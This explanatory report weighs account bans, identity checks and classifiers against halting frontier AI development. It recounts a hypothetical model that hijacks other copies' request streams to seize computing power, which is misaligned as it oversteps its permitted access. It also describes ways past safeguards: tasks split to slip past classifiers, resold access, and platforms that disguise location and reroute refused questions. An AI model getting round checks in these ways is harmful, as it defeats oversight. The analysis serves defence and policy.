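# Whether account bans, know-your-customer rules and classifiers can substitute for halting AI development after misuse

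## What the controls are and what a halt would mean

Companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, mostly keep them on their own servers and sell access over the internet, through a chat page or a programming interface (API) that other software can call. Some customers misuse that access, deliberately using a model to do harm, such as breaking into computer systems, defrauding people or getting help with dangerous biology. Developers respond with access controls. They ban accounts, check who their customers are and filter what the model will answer. Some people argue that the development of stronger models should stop after serious misuse, at least for a time.

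The simplest case in the dispute is a developer that finds a hacking group among its users, bans it and goes on training a more capable model. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers several such discoveries between December 2025 and August 2026, all involving Claude models. Whether the ban is enough depends on whether the group can get the same help again, from this company or another, and on how much more the group could do with the next model.

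### From sign-up to ban

The first control a user may encounter is a know-your-customer (KYC) check, familiar from banking, which verifies a customer's identity and sometimes their institution and purpose. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes a check that applies only to some users. They may be prompted when they try to use certain capabilities or during what the company calls routine integrity checks. An individual shows a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie; someone acting for an organisation also supplies its legal name, address and registration number. An outside firm, Persona, collects and stores the images, and Anthropic looks at them when necessary, such as to review an appeal.

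An identity check works only if the document is genuine and belongs to the person presenting it. Even then, it identifies the customer without showing what they intend to do, and it covers only direct customers. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) notes that paying users are easier to identify than people who reach a model through somebody else's application. Identity checks can also widen access, as in trusted access programmes, where a developer gives vetted users capabilities that it withholds from everyone else.

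The request then passes through a classifier, which is a separate model or a probe attached to the main model's internal activity. It scores requests and answers and blocks those that look dangerous. The developer runs it automatically. The classifier requires readable content at the moment of use, but it does not require the user's identity, and the developer does not have to keep any records afterwards.

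Its persistent problem is the jailbreak, an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should refuse. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), about a model it had released days earlier, Anthropic said it suspected that no provider could currently resist jailbreaks perfectly. It aimed instead to make each jailbreak either unlock only a narrow range of help or take a lot of resources to find, and to catch successful ones quickly through monitoring.

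Dual use, where the same knowledge serves good and bad ends, makes filtering harder still. According to Anthropic, the suspected jailbreak behind the government's directive amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. People who defend computer systems do that every day. A classifier strict enough to block every such request would block them too, and many users had already complained that Fable's safeguards were too broad.

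Monitoring and investigation can later uncover misuse that the classifier missed, but this requires retained logs. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that the most sophisticated misuse can consist of many tasks spread over several sessions and accounts, so a system that examines each exchange alone and then discards it will miss the pattern. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) makes the same argument, giving the examples of users who repeatedly probe safeguards or disguise a threat as routine research.

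OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs of API use for up to 30 days by default, though approved customers can have their content left out of them. Anthropic introduced 30-day retention with Fable 5. When its automated systems flag a chat as a violation, Anthropic may keep the text for up to two years and the classifier scores for up to seven.

Human investigators come in at this stage. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes how they start from an automated alert, a tip from a partner or public information, then review what the user did and how. Where the evidence allows, they identify who is behind the activity. Then they ban the accounts, share the findings with governments and others when relevant, and use them to improve the classifiers. A ban therefore does a little more than remove one user, because the next user who tries the same method may face a better classifier.

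Business customers have objected to leaving their prompts on a developer's servers, and developers now offer compromises that change who operates this last control. Under Anthropic's scheme, the customer can store the logs in its own cloud account. Automated systems scan them and send alerts to the customer's staff, with no review by Anthropic employees. Under OpenAI's scheme, OpenAI receives the category and severity of an alert but none of the content, and can use that information to decide whether to act. Either arrangement should help if a criminal steals a bank's access key. Alerts that go to the customer's own staff would do much less if the customer were the wrongdoer, so that type of scheme depends heavily on the developer checking beforehand who the customer is.

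A ban also applies only at the company that imposes it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that people who misuse AI may use different models at different points in their work. The main reason to doubt that bans contain much misuse is displacement, in which a blocked user moves to another account, provider or model.

### Four things people call halting

Calls to "halt" AI after misuse can refer to quite different acts, and they do not have the same effect on a hacking group.

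A developer can withdraw a model it has already released. Anthropic did this on 12 June 2026, when the US government, concerned about the suspected jailbreak, ordered it to cut off foreign nationals from Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users. Anthropic restored access on 1 July. Withdrawing a model immediately stops misusers from using it, but also stops everyone else.

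A developer can instead withhold a finished model. Harvey (2026) recounts in *US Directive Forces Anthropic to Disable Fable 5 Worldwide* that before Fable 5, Anthropic had kept its Mythos model from the public because of its hacking abilities and given it only to selected partners. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI has a standing rule not to deploy a model whose capabilities reach a "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. A developer can continue training while it withholds a model.

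Stopping one developer's training goes further, and OpenAI recently did this in part. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards, on the latest models it meant to deploy. OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold when the company published the report on 18 August, while smaller-scale training continued. Eleven days earlier, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) had suggested that this could be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber concerns.

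Finally, every frontier developer could stop training at once, by agreement or under law. This has no precedent.

Strictly, only a stop to training counts as a halt, whether by one developer, several or all, because it stops the development of more capable models. People also use the word more loosely, which causes confusion. When Anthropic objected to the June directive, it warned that applying the same standard across the industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments". That would stop releases, but the laboratories could have continued training.

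A halt in the strict sense stops the training of new models but leaves current ones on sale. A hacking group with a working account would keep the help it already gets and lose only the help it would have had from the next model. A developer that stopped training would therefore still need to ban people who misuse its current models.

### The ladder of responses

O'Brien, Ee and Williams, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, list five levels of action a developer can take when a model already in use turns out to be dangerous. The levels run roughly from least to most severe.

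| Level | What the developer restricts | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Users | Blocking particular people or groups; admitting only a vetted list |
| 2 | Frequency of use | Caps on prompts per hour, on users or on applications |
| 3 | Capabilities | Filtering outputs; removing the option to retrain the model for a special task; limiting its autonomy |
| 4 | Uses | Prohibiting high-stakes applications; cutting off web browsing and other tools |
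| 5 | The whole model | Removal from the market; powering off; destruction; a moratorium on re-deployment until an independent review approves it |

O'Brien and colleagues call this a toolbox and expect developers to combine the levels. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) restates the scheme as a spectrum and adds that it depends on continuous logging and thresholds set in advance. Account bans, supported by identity checks, are at the bottom. Classifiers are at level 3, and withdrawing a released model is at level 5.

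The list begins after release, so it has no level for withholding a finished model. The closest is the moratorium on re-deployment. Stopping training would go further than the highest level on the list.

Developers have good reason to start at a low level, because a shutdown can break every product that customers have built on the model and send them to a competitor, possibly a less careful one. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta pulled its science model Galactica after three days, but, as O'Brien and colleagues observe, neither had been out long enough for much to depend on it. A weak control at a lower level can also force a developer to the top level, as happened with Fable 5. The government had asked for a restriction on some users, but because there was no working nationality check, the developer had to remove the model for all of them.

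Two of the scenarios in *Deployment Corrections* concern misuse. In one, a company raises the number of prompts per hour that customers may send, and people use the extra capacity to run a campaign against a small country's government and to steal trade secrets about computer chips. The company restores the old cap for everyone except safety-critical customers it has already approved. It identifies the culprits, adds restrictions and tracking, and lifts the cap some months later, all without a halt to training.

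In the other scenario, a powerful model from another company has leaked, and people use it to devise attacks that defeat the filters on a developer's stronger commercial model. Automatic bans and filters catch some of the attacks, but the developer cannot fix the weaknesses quickly enough, and the commercial model gives out a process for making airborne rabies. The developer then removes that model from the market. Misuse can therefore go beyond the lower levels, and how far it goes depends on whether the filters work.

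### Misuse and a model's own misbehaviour

Another scenario involves no malicious user. A user asks a model to develop a universal antiviral. The copy working on the task gets more computing power by hacking into the stream of customer requests to other copies and replacing those requests with pieces of its own problem. The security team shuts the model down overnight without waiting for the chief executive to wake up. After the team traces the hack to the model itself, the company keeps the model offline and cancels its planned further training. It also presses the rest of the industry not to release any new model trained with more than 70% of the computing power used to train this one until a suitable test for such behaviour exists.

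Banning the user would have been useless here, because the user meant no harm and every other copy of the model has the same tendency. A ban removes a malicious person's intent, at least from that company's service, but it does not remove intent, or its equivalent, that originates in the model. Addressing that requires changing the model, confining it or delaying its successor.

Unlike identity checks and bans, classifiers and logs can help with a misbehaving model as well as with misuse by people, because they examine what happens rather than who asked for it. OpenAI now runs classifiers on the internal activity of its strongest models during training and testing with tools, and passes suspicious cases to more thorough automated investigators. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that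 this monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

OpenAI's pause in August 2026 falls mostly in this category. It had two causes, neither of them a banned customer. One was a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, after which OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. The other was evidence about an unreleased model called Astra. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company judged Astra a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, a level at which its own policy had committed it to pausing development. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that this means the model can, given suitable tools and access, find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without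 a human directing each step.

That ability would also be dangerous in a criminal's hands, so capability matters to both problems. But at the Critical level the framework requires safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans a release. A hacker with an account can't use a model that isn't available to customers, so the rule makes most sense as protection against theft of the model or against what the model might do by itself.

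### What counts as a substitute

The controls described so far depend on the model running on its developer's servers. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters (the numbers that training produces), then run and alter the model. Running a copy requires no account, so the developer cannot check users' identities or ban them. Prompts do not pass through the developer's systems, so the developer cannot filter or log them. O'Brien and colleagues exclude such models from their proposals for this reason, calling the restrictions "largely unenforceable".

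Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports Anthropic's position that a pause on its most capable models would not be required if the safeguards in its 186-page report were followed. Judging such a claim about misuse requires a standard. Access controls substitute for a halt if using them keeps the harm from misuse at or below what would remain under a halt, and has smaller downsides than a halt would.

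After a halt, people could still misuse the models already on sale and the ones already on their own computers. Controls therefore do not have to stop all misuse to substitute for a halt, but they do have to prevent the additional harm that each stronger model would make possible. Controls also have drawbacks, including refused requests from honest users, identity documents in a contractor's files, and stored conversations. These have to be weighed against what people would lose by not having the next model. Even if controls stopped every criminal, a halt might still be justified because models misbehave on their own.

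## What a control must achieve to replace a halt

Researchers have written a lot about when access controls should work, but usually to answer narrower questions than whether they can replace a halt, such as whether to publish a model or how to filter its answers. Whether the controls work depends largely on what a blocked person can use instead and how long defenders have before everyone can use the restricted capability.

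### Lending a tool without giving it away

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) sets out the basic rationale for access controls. A trained model is both a file that people can copy and alter and a tool that they can use. By keeping the file on its own servers, a developer can let people use the tool without giving up control of it. Laboratories that make DNA to order work in a similar way, screening each order before they fill it.

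Rules about use work only if nobody can get the same system without them. Shevlane therefore adds controls on modification and reproduction, such as keeping the parameters secret and capping the number of queries. A cap makes it harder to train an imitation on the model's answers, a technique called distillation. But these controls don't stop a rival from building an equally capable model and publishing it. The weakest premise of structured access is that a model is hard to reproduce, because for any given level of capability that eventually stops being true.

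### The price honest users pay

Nearly every measure against misuse also hinders legitimate use. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff and propose judging a measure by multiplying two ratios. The value ratio is the total harm from misuse divided by the total value of legitimate use. The targetedness ratio is the share of misuses the measure catches divided by the share of legitimate uses it catches, adjusted for how badly it disrupts each. If the product is above 1, the harm the measure prevents exceeds the value it destroys.

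Suppose, with invented numbers, that one request in a thousand is misuse and that each misuse does 500 times as much harm as an honest request does good. The value ratio is then about 0.5. A filter that blocks 80% of misuses and 2% of honest requests has a targetedness ratio of 40, so the product is 20 and the filter is worth having. In security testing, where bad requests look like good ones, the same filter might still block 80% of misuses but also block 40% of honest requests. The product would then fall to 1, meaning the filter would do as much harm as good.

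A halt has a targetedness ratio of 1 by the same arithmetic, because it denies the next model to honest users and criminals alike. On grounds of misuse alone, a halt is therefore worthwhile only if the model's misuses would do more harm than its legitimate uses would do good. Anderljung and Hazell think some systems do more harm than good, such as an app that removes people's clothes in photographs. A general-purpose model has far more legitimate uses, so its misuses would have to do enormous harm to justify a halt.

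Their framework depends on someone being able to tell misuse from legitimate use, which is difficult when the same knowledge serves both. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes refusing ambiguous requests by default and letting users unlock categories of knowledge by passing a suitable check, such as proof of identity or a biosafety certificate. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) train a model so that knowledge of a subject such as virology collects in a separate module, which the developer can remove for users who don't need it. Either approach would spare honest users some refusals, but the developer would have to judge users' credentials correctly.

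### Compared with what

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argue that analysts should measure marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what people could already do with existing technology or other models. Under their method, analysts identify a specific threat, establish the existing risk and defences, and then look for evidence of added risk. They also assess how easily defenders could respond and state their assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against this method and found six incomplete. Their provisional analysis, in early 2024, found low marginal risk from open-weight models that search for software flaws and considerable marginal risk from those that make fake sexual images of real people.

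A ban takes away only the difference between the developer's model and the best model the banned person can still use. The choice of baseline matters because each month's new open-weight model may add almost nothing to the previous month's, while the total over a year is large. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) warns that a comparison made at release does not establish how much harm follows later, and that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing tools.

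Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their low estimate for software flaws assumes defenders will keep better access to the best tools and the balance between attack and defence will not shift dramatically as models improve. After two years of rapid progress, the estimate depends heavily on that assumption. Their method also leaves out the benefits of releasing a model and any dangers nobody has thought of yet.

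### Buying time

The alternatives improve because any given level of performance keeps getting cheaper. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) models how better chips and algorithms let more people afford a given capability, while also letting the biggest spenders go further. The biggest spenders therefore usually discover a dangerous capability first, and others reach it later. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites the early example of OpenAI's GPT-3, which cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing to train in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that.

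Toner (2025), in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, concludes that trying to keep a given capability from criminals permanently would be futile and oppressive. A government can monitor the few enormous computing clusters that train the most advanced models. But once AI can help a novice attack a power grid, the equipment needed for that capability soon shrinks, and containing it would mean monitoring more and more people. Toner proposes treating the gap between frontier models and widely available ones as an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which society knows what criminals will soon be able to do and can prepare. She supports delaying the spread of new capabilities, which lengthens the buffer, and better forecasting, which lets preparation start earlier.

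Bernardi and colleagues give the example of how a company could prepare for personalised phishing emails sent to steal its secrets. The company can make staff contact details harder to find, which discourages attempts. It can train staff and limit who can open sensitive files, which makes an attempt less likely to succeed. It can also plant false documents on its servers, which makes a successful theft less useful to the thief.

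This works only if institutions act faster than the capability spreads, and they may not. Bernardi and colleagues note that societies took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood, and that some harm from AI could be irreversible. Toner concedes that the buffer may be too short. It could also disappear without warning if someone found a technique that made models already in circulation much better at hacking.

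Defenders are now using such a buffer. Under Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, selected partners use Anthropic's Mythos model to find and fix flaws in important software. Just Security counts 11 founding partners and 40 other organisations, and reports that at least one outside group gained access to Mythos through a vendor. In *Beyond Glasswing*, Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) worry more that defenders will waste the time they have. They compare this with China's zero-Covid policy, which kept the virus out for two years but left many elderly people unvaccinated and ended in a devastating wave of deaths. According to Aspen Digital, Mythos and other new models have sped up the discovery of flaws but not their repair. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026), a mathematical model of the contest between attackers and defenders, treats discovery and patching as separate bottlenecks, so faster discovery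 alone would not keep defenders ahead.

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, derives the odds that a head start works. Suppose selected defenders put protection in place at an average rate of μ a year, adversaries acquire an equivalent model at a rate of λ, and the developer publishes its own after τ years. The chance that defenders finish first is

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − exp(−(μ + λ)τ)).

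If defenders need two years on average and adversaries three months, a one-year head start succeeds about 11% of the time, and making it longer hardly helps. With the paper's baseline rates, under which defenders need about five months and adversaries just over a year, the chance is about 70%. Both sets of rates are illustrative, but they show that knowing the length of a head start is of little use without also knowing how fast each side works.

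### A model with invented numbers

A simple calculation can put controls and halts on the same scale. Let F be the uplift from the guarded frontier model, meaning how much more a person can achieve with it than without AI. Let O be the uplift from the best unguarded alternative, usually an open-weight model, and let e be the chance of evading the controls. Someone who evades them gets F, and someone who fails falls back on O:

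**expected uplift = eF + (1 − e)O**

Even perfect controls, with e at zero, leave O.

The following numbers are invented and chosen for easy arithmetic. F starts at 100 and grows by 5 a month. O trails by six months, so it starts at 70. One person in five gets past the controls, so e is 0.2 and expected uplift at the start is 76. Twelve months later the results are:

| Policy | F | O | Uplift without controls | Uplift with controls |
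|---|---|---|---|---|
| No halt | 160 | 130 | 160 | 136 |
| Halt at closed labs only | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Halt that binds everyone | 100 | 70 | 100 | 76 |

The second row assumes that open developers continue at half their former pace, because they learn partly from the closed labs' models and would have less to copy.

Without a halt, controls reduce the uplift by 24 points, both at first and a year later, which equals 4.8 months of progress. Controls therefore set misusers back by 4.8 months but don't slow the growth in what they can do. A halt that binds everyone stops that growth. For the first 4.8 months, controls without a halt leave misusers with less uplift than a universal halt without controls would. After that the halt does better, by a margin that grows every month. The two work best together, because during a halt controls still keep most people away from the strongest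 existing model.

A halt at the closed labs alone does much less. By month 12 the open models have caught up, so the controls restrict only what people can get elsewhere. If open developers kept up their full pace instead, O would reach 130 and misusers would use the open models, leaving them only 6 points worse off than with controls and no halt. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, reaches a similar conclusion in a model of competing labs, although the danger there is loss of control. When one lab slows down, its rivals slow only part of the way, so the industry gets only part of the safety that a rule binding everyone would bring.

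The universal halt in the bottom row is also by far the hardest to bring about. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which proposes a halt of this kind, says it would need global enforcement and limits on both computing power and research into algorithms, because progress in one can make up for restrictions on the other. Pilz and colleagues expect a coordinated pause to work only while few actors have the capability. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute points out that nuclear controls took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, although enriched uranium provided a physical bottleneck. The 76 in the table is therefore what a universal halt would achieve if governments could enforce it perfectly.

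### What would change the ranking

The calculation includes only misusers' gains, but defenders use frontier models too and would not get the next one under a halt. Suppose each point of defenders' capability cancels c points of misusers' uplift. In the year without a halt, misusers facing controls go from 76 to 136 and trusted defenders go from 100 to 160, a gain of 60 for each. If c is above 1, the ranking reverses, and continuing development leaves society safer than a universal halt would.

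The value of c probably differs from field to field. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) had AI agents attack and defend systems in live contests, and the attackers had no statistically significant advantage, even when a successful defence had to keep the service running. Those 15-minute contests favoured defenders more than a hospital with a slow patching process would. The paper also lists reasons to expect attackers to come out ahead, among them that an attacker needs only one working flaw and can fail many times. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that critical sectors hesitate to adopt AI tools because there are no standard ways to check the tools' quality, which doesn't hold attackers back. In biology c may be lower still. Pilz and colleagues suggest that even a very capable protein model might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one.

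Defenders would also keep their current tools during a halt. If repairs are the bottleneck, as Aspen Digital's review suggests, they could spend the halt fixing flaws that existing models have already found. They would then lose little by not having the next model, at least for a while.

Misusers would also keep their current tools, so the 76 points would remain available to them every month. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that existing models would strain defences even if progress stalled, particularly once people connect them to tools and to software that lets the models work through long tasks. The cap in the calculation would therefore probably rise gradually.

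The formula also assumes that every blocked person moves to the alternative, but some will give up. If only half of them move, controls without a halt leave an expected uplift of 84 at month 12, lower than the 100 under a universal halt without controls. A halt combined with controls would still do best, at 48. So if most blocked people give up, a government that could adopt only one of the two policies might reasonably choose controls, at least for the first year or so.

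Controls are much less effective against skilled misusers. For a casual fraudster who has a 5% chance of evading the controls and a 10% chance of switching to an open model after failing, expected uplift at month 12 without a halt is about 20. For a practised hacking group that evades the controls 80% of the time and always finds a substitute, it is 154, nearly as much as with no controls. Commey also distinguishes opportunists from sophisticated adversaries when comparing ways to release a model, and finds that restriction delays only people without a substitute. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, permanent controlled access was the best policy in 2.5% of cases when opportunistic misuse was in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 38.2% when it was in the highest. These percentages depend heavily on the ranges Commey chose, but it makes sense that controlled access does better when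 there is more opportunistic misuse.

Averages can also mislead if harm jumps at a threshold. Pilz and colleagues note that a model's performance may improve smoothly while a practical capability appears abruptly. Suppose a catastrophic attack becomes feasible at an uplift of 150. Without a halt, the people who evade controls reach that level in month 10 and everyone else in month 16. At month 12, a fifth of those who try already have an uplift of 160, even though the average is only 136. The best argument for a universal halt is that it would keep all of them below the threshold for as long as it lasted.

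If the threshold is 90 instead, the frontier model has already passed it, so a universal halt without controls would leave the attack available to everyone. Controls alone would keep most people below the threshold until the open models crossed it in month 4.

### What the evidence has to supply

Choosing between controls and a halt therefore requires estimates of the chance of evasion, the lag, the amount of displacement, and the harm that people actually do with the uplift they get.

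In the calculation without a halt, perfect controls would lower the month-12 figure only from 136 to 130, while letting half of all misusers through would raise it to 145. Cutting open models' lag from six months to three would raise the figure to 148, and doubling the lag to twelve months would lower it to 112. Better filters therefore have a limited effect if open models are close behind. Ee and Kraprayoon estimate from past trends that the real lag is about eight months.

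Displacement is harder to observe, because a developer that bans someone usually cannot see where they go next. Even a good estimate of uplift does not show how much harm will follow, because a person with a capable model may still lack the money, materials, vulnerable target or patience to carry out an attack. Neither controls nor a halt prevents much harm if few people turn their uplift into damage, though even a low rate of evasion may be too high if a handful can do enormous damage.

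## What developers' records of banned users show

Only the developer of a closed model can see what its users type, so most of what outsiders know about evasion and displacement comes from developers' reports on the people they have banned. OpenAI began publishing such reports in February 2024 and had described more than 40 networks by October 2025. Anthropic and Google publish them too. Each company chooses which cases to include and assesses its own controls.

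### How a case becomes a report

Investigations can begin with a classifier or a tip from outside the company. In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application, and Anthropic looked further because the research was to take place at a military institute. In a case in the Central African Republic, a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that tracks the Russian mercenary group, led Anthropic to an account that was writing pro-Russian material for a local radio station.

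Investigators then read the account's history and try to work out who is behind it. Some users reveal this themselves. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance scam, probably run from Cambodia, in which a few workers gave their occupation as "scammer" when asking ChatGPT for tax advice. In other cases the evidence is circumstantial, such as the language of the prompts or the hours of activity, and investigators state how confident they are in their conclusion. For example, Anthropic had only medium confidence that a contractor rather than a government office ran one Chinese programme for monitoring dissidents.

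Developers publish accounts of some of the cases in which they ban users, but they have much more difficulty establishing what happened outside their services. Anthropic can see an influence campaign being prepared before any social media company can, but it can't follow the campaign once the operators publish. OpenAI had to judge one romance scam mainly from what the scammers typed. Their messages suggested that they were working on hundreds of targets at a time and taking in thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI could not verify this, and the scammers had some reason to exaggerate because they reported to a boss.

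### What the reports leave out

A report on banned users omits everyone who misused a model without being caught. People who split their work across enough accounts, or who reach a model through a service that stores no prompts, are less likely to appear in it. The report therefore probably overrepresents careless users, which makes the controls look more effective than they are.

Anthropic says the cases in its September 2026 report "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it found. Anyone who read only these cases would overestimate how skilled and ambitious the ordinary banned user is.

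Each company also sees only its own part of an operation. One Chinese app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake personas on dating apps, and the personas talked to at least 25,000 people over two weeks in April 2026. A smaller model from another developer suggested replies for the studio's human workers, and a third model made the profile pictures. Anthropic worked this out and told the other companies. Investigators who don't find such links may count a customer as stopped when it has only moved to a rival.

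A company that plans to keep training stronger models benefits if readers conclude that bans are enough. It may also benefit from its choice of which offenders to report. In its report, Anthropic accuses seven Chinese laboratories, some of them its competitors, of copying Claude. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes campaigns against data centres, which OpenAI needs, and against OpenAI itself. These interests are a reason to give more weight to what the companies admit against their own interest, though they don't make the other findings false.

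Developers disclose a fair amount about their safeguards' failures. In one Chinese surveillance case, according to Anthropic, Claude refused a request but, after further prompting, produced guidance that named ten private citizens for the police to control. An Iranian user who openly asked for malicious software was refused nine times out of ten, but the safeguards did worse when he split the work into small, innocent-looking tasks. Outsiders have also confirmed parts of the records. Microsoft described one method used by a Russian group in the records in July 2026, and the FBI has warned the public about a scam that OpenAI found in its logs.

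### Two hacking groups

Anthropic tracks a Russian espionage group under the label GTG-20006. It says the group's activity fits public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group linked to the Russian state. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It copied email from at least eight, stole the software for a drone's vision system, and took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency.

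Claude was involved at every stage. It helped choose targets, ran parts of the break-ins and sorted hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. When a security product recognised one of the group's tools, AI agents rewrote the tool until the product no longer recognised it. The people mostly stepped in to improve the automated workflows. They were experienced spies who could have done much of this without AI, so AI mainly made them faster. Defenders used to set attackers back each time they learned to recognise a tool, but this group could now rewrite its tools with little effort.

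GTG-10007's resources were less obvious. Anthropic placed the group's Chinese-speaking operators in Changsha and identified two as undergraduates. The group targeted about fifty organisations, took students' personal data from an education company and retrieved citizens' records from a government agency in Southeast Asia. It also used Claude around the clock, including while the operators were away, to look for unknown flaws in security products. One of its workflows produced more than a dozen possible findings in a month. In its own laboratory, the group confirmed several previously unknown flaws in one major security product.

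Anthropic banned the accounts in both cases and added what it had learned to its detection. For GTG-10007, it also set up monitoring for related accounts. It gives no start or end date for either operation and does not say which control caught them, so outsiders can't calculate how long a capable group can use the service before being caught. The same report gives durations for two other cases. An affiliate of the ShinyHunters extortion gang worked for about three weeks using one stolen access key. A lone French-speaking activist used stolen keys in a month-long campaign and broke into at least 14 of 42 political and media targets.

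The attacks were much faster. One ShinyHunters breach took a few hours from first entry to bulk data theft. Another went from a single stolen credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. If a ban takes weeks, it limits the number of victims but does little for the first ones. Only a control that acts at the moment of the request, such as a classifier, could have protected them.

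A banned user also keeps whatever the model has already made. GTG-10007 keeps its collection of working exploits. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards for the country's intelligence service. The finished system runs on local machines with a local model, and Anthropic says closing his account did not affect it. A group in northern Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for rockets had built a simulation toolkit that works offline before the ban. The group's one known test firing appears to have failed. Anthropic says its bans in the weapons cases "shut down the whole operation", which seems inconsistent with the offline toolkit unless "operation" means only the part that ran on Claude.

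### Five biology cases

Anthropic's five biology cases are, as far as the company knows, the first evidence of this kind that a private firm has published. Anthropic says the people involved are working scientists and does not claim that they meant harm. If they meant none, the cases are not misuse in the strict sense. They still show how people who badly want a frontier model get around the controls on it.

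| Research | What Claude did | How long | What the classifier did | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity | After the first block, wrote software for the platform and edited research papers | Weeks beyond the first bans in May 2026 | Blocked the grant application | Operator returned within days |
| Adapting bird flu to mammals | Helped with study design, data analysis and editing | Several weeks, thousands of messages | Kept the work on weak models | Anthropic banned the account |
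| How orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, evade immunity | Drafted a complete grant application | About an hour, within a few days of resold access | Let it through | Anthropic banned the account |
| A catalogue of animal venoms and a method for improving on them | Helped build both | No duration given | Let it through by design | Ban in May 2026 for access from an unsupported region |
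| Redesigning toxins for a national research programme | Helped with the designs and with quarterly progress reports | No duration given | Let it through by design | Ban in May 2026 for access from an unsupported region |

The chikungunya case is the clearest test of a ban in these records. The blocked application led Anthropic to a platform that served dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists, in countries where Anthropic doesn't sell its services. The platform disguised its users' location and sent their requests through a service that kept no record of the content. Its developer had already arranged for a competitor's model to receive the questions that Claude refused.

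At the end of its investigation in May, Anthropic banned every account it had connected to the platform. It also worked with partners to take down the networks that carried the traffic, and told governments and the other affected laboratories. This was about as thorough as a ban can be. The operator was back within days, and within weeks was developing the platform on ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities. Meanwhile, the scientists kept reaching Claude through partners that stored no data.

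The classifier worked better than the ban. After returning, the operator changed the platform to send biology questions to more permissive models from the start. An automatic test checked each new version and failed it if a question that Claude normally refuses reached Claude. The test suggests that the operator was losing customers because of the refusals. In the terms of the earlier calculation, the operator's chance of evading the ban was close to one, but the chance of getting a forbidden answer from Claude was apparently low enough that the operator stopped trying.

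The refusals may not have made much difference to the research, because the refused questions were sent to a rival's model, and Anthropic neither names that model nor estimates how far it fell short of Claude. One developer's strict classifier can achieve little while a competitor with a similarly capable model has a lax one. Claude also continued to help with related tasks. It wrote much of the code that sent questions to the other model, because the software's developer described the job as a fix for excessive refusals. It also edited the chikungunya team's papers, which described the changes to the virus as losses of function rather than gains.

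The bird flu researcher did not get as far, although they had a credible institution, a disguised location and an anonymous email account, and exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. The classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models block work on making a pathogen more likely to cause a pandemic, so all the exchanges took place on Sonnet 4 and, after Anthropic retired that model, on Haiku 4.5. Neither model can do expert-level biology. Anthropic estimates that the help was mostly clerical and much less than a stronger model would have given.

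This is the best evidence in the records that a classifier can reduce uplift without stopping the user. However, the estimate of uplift is Anthropic's own, and Anthropic could not see whether the researcher was also using another company's model. The fallback models were safe only because they were weak. If a developer's cheapest model in two years is as capable as its best one is now, that model will need the same classifier.

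The classifier did not intervene in the orthopoxvirus case, though the model was Opus 5 and the application covered everything from the central hypothesis to dosing. The stated aim was to weaken the virus. Knowing which genes defeat the immune system serves that aim, but it would equally help someone who wanted to preserve or strengthen those genes. The classifier was not meant to intervene in the two toxin cases, because Anthropic designed it to keep novices away from known biological weapons. One of the researchers told Claude to keep the descriptions of the toxins vague in official progress reports, an instruction that might have made a human reader suspicious.

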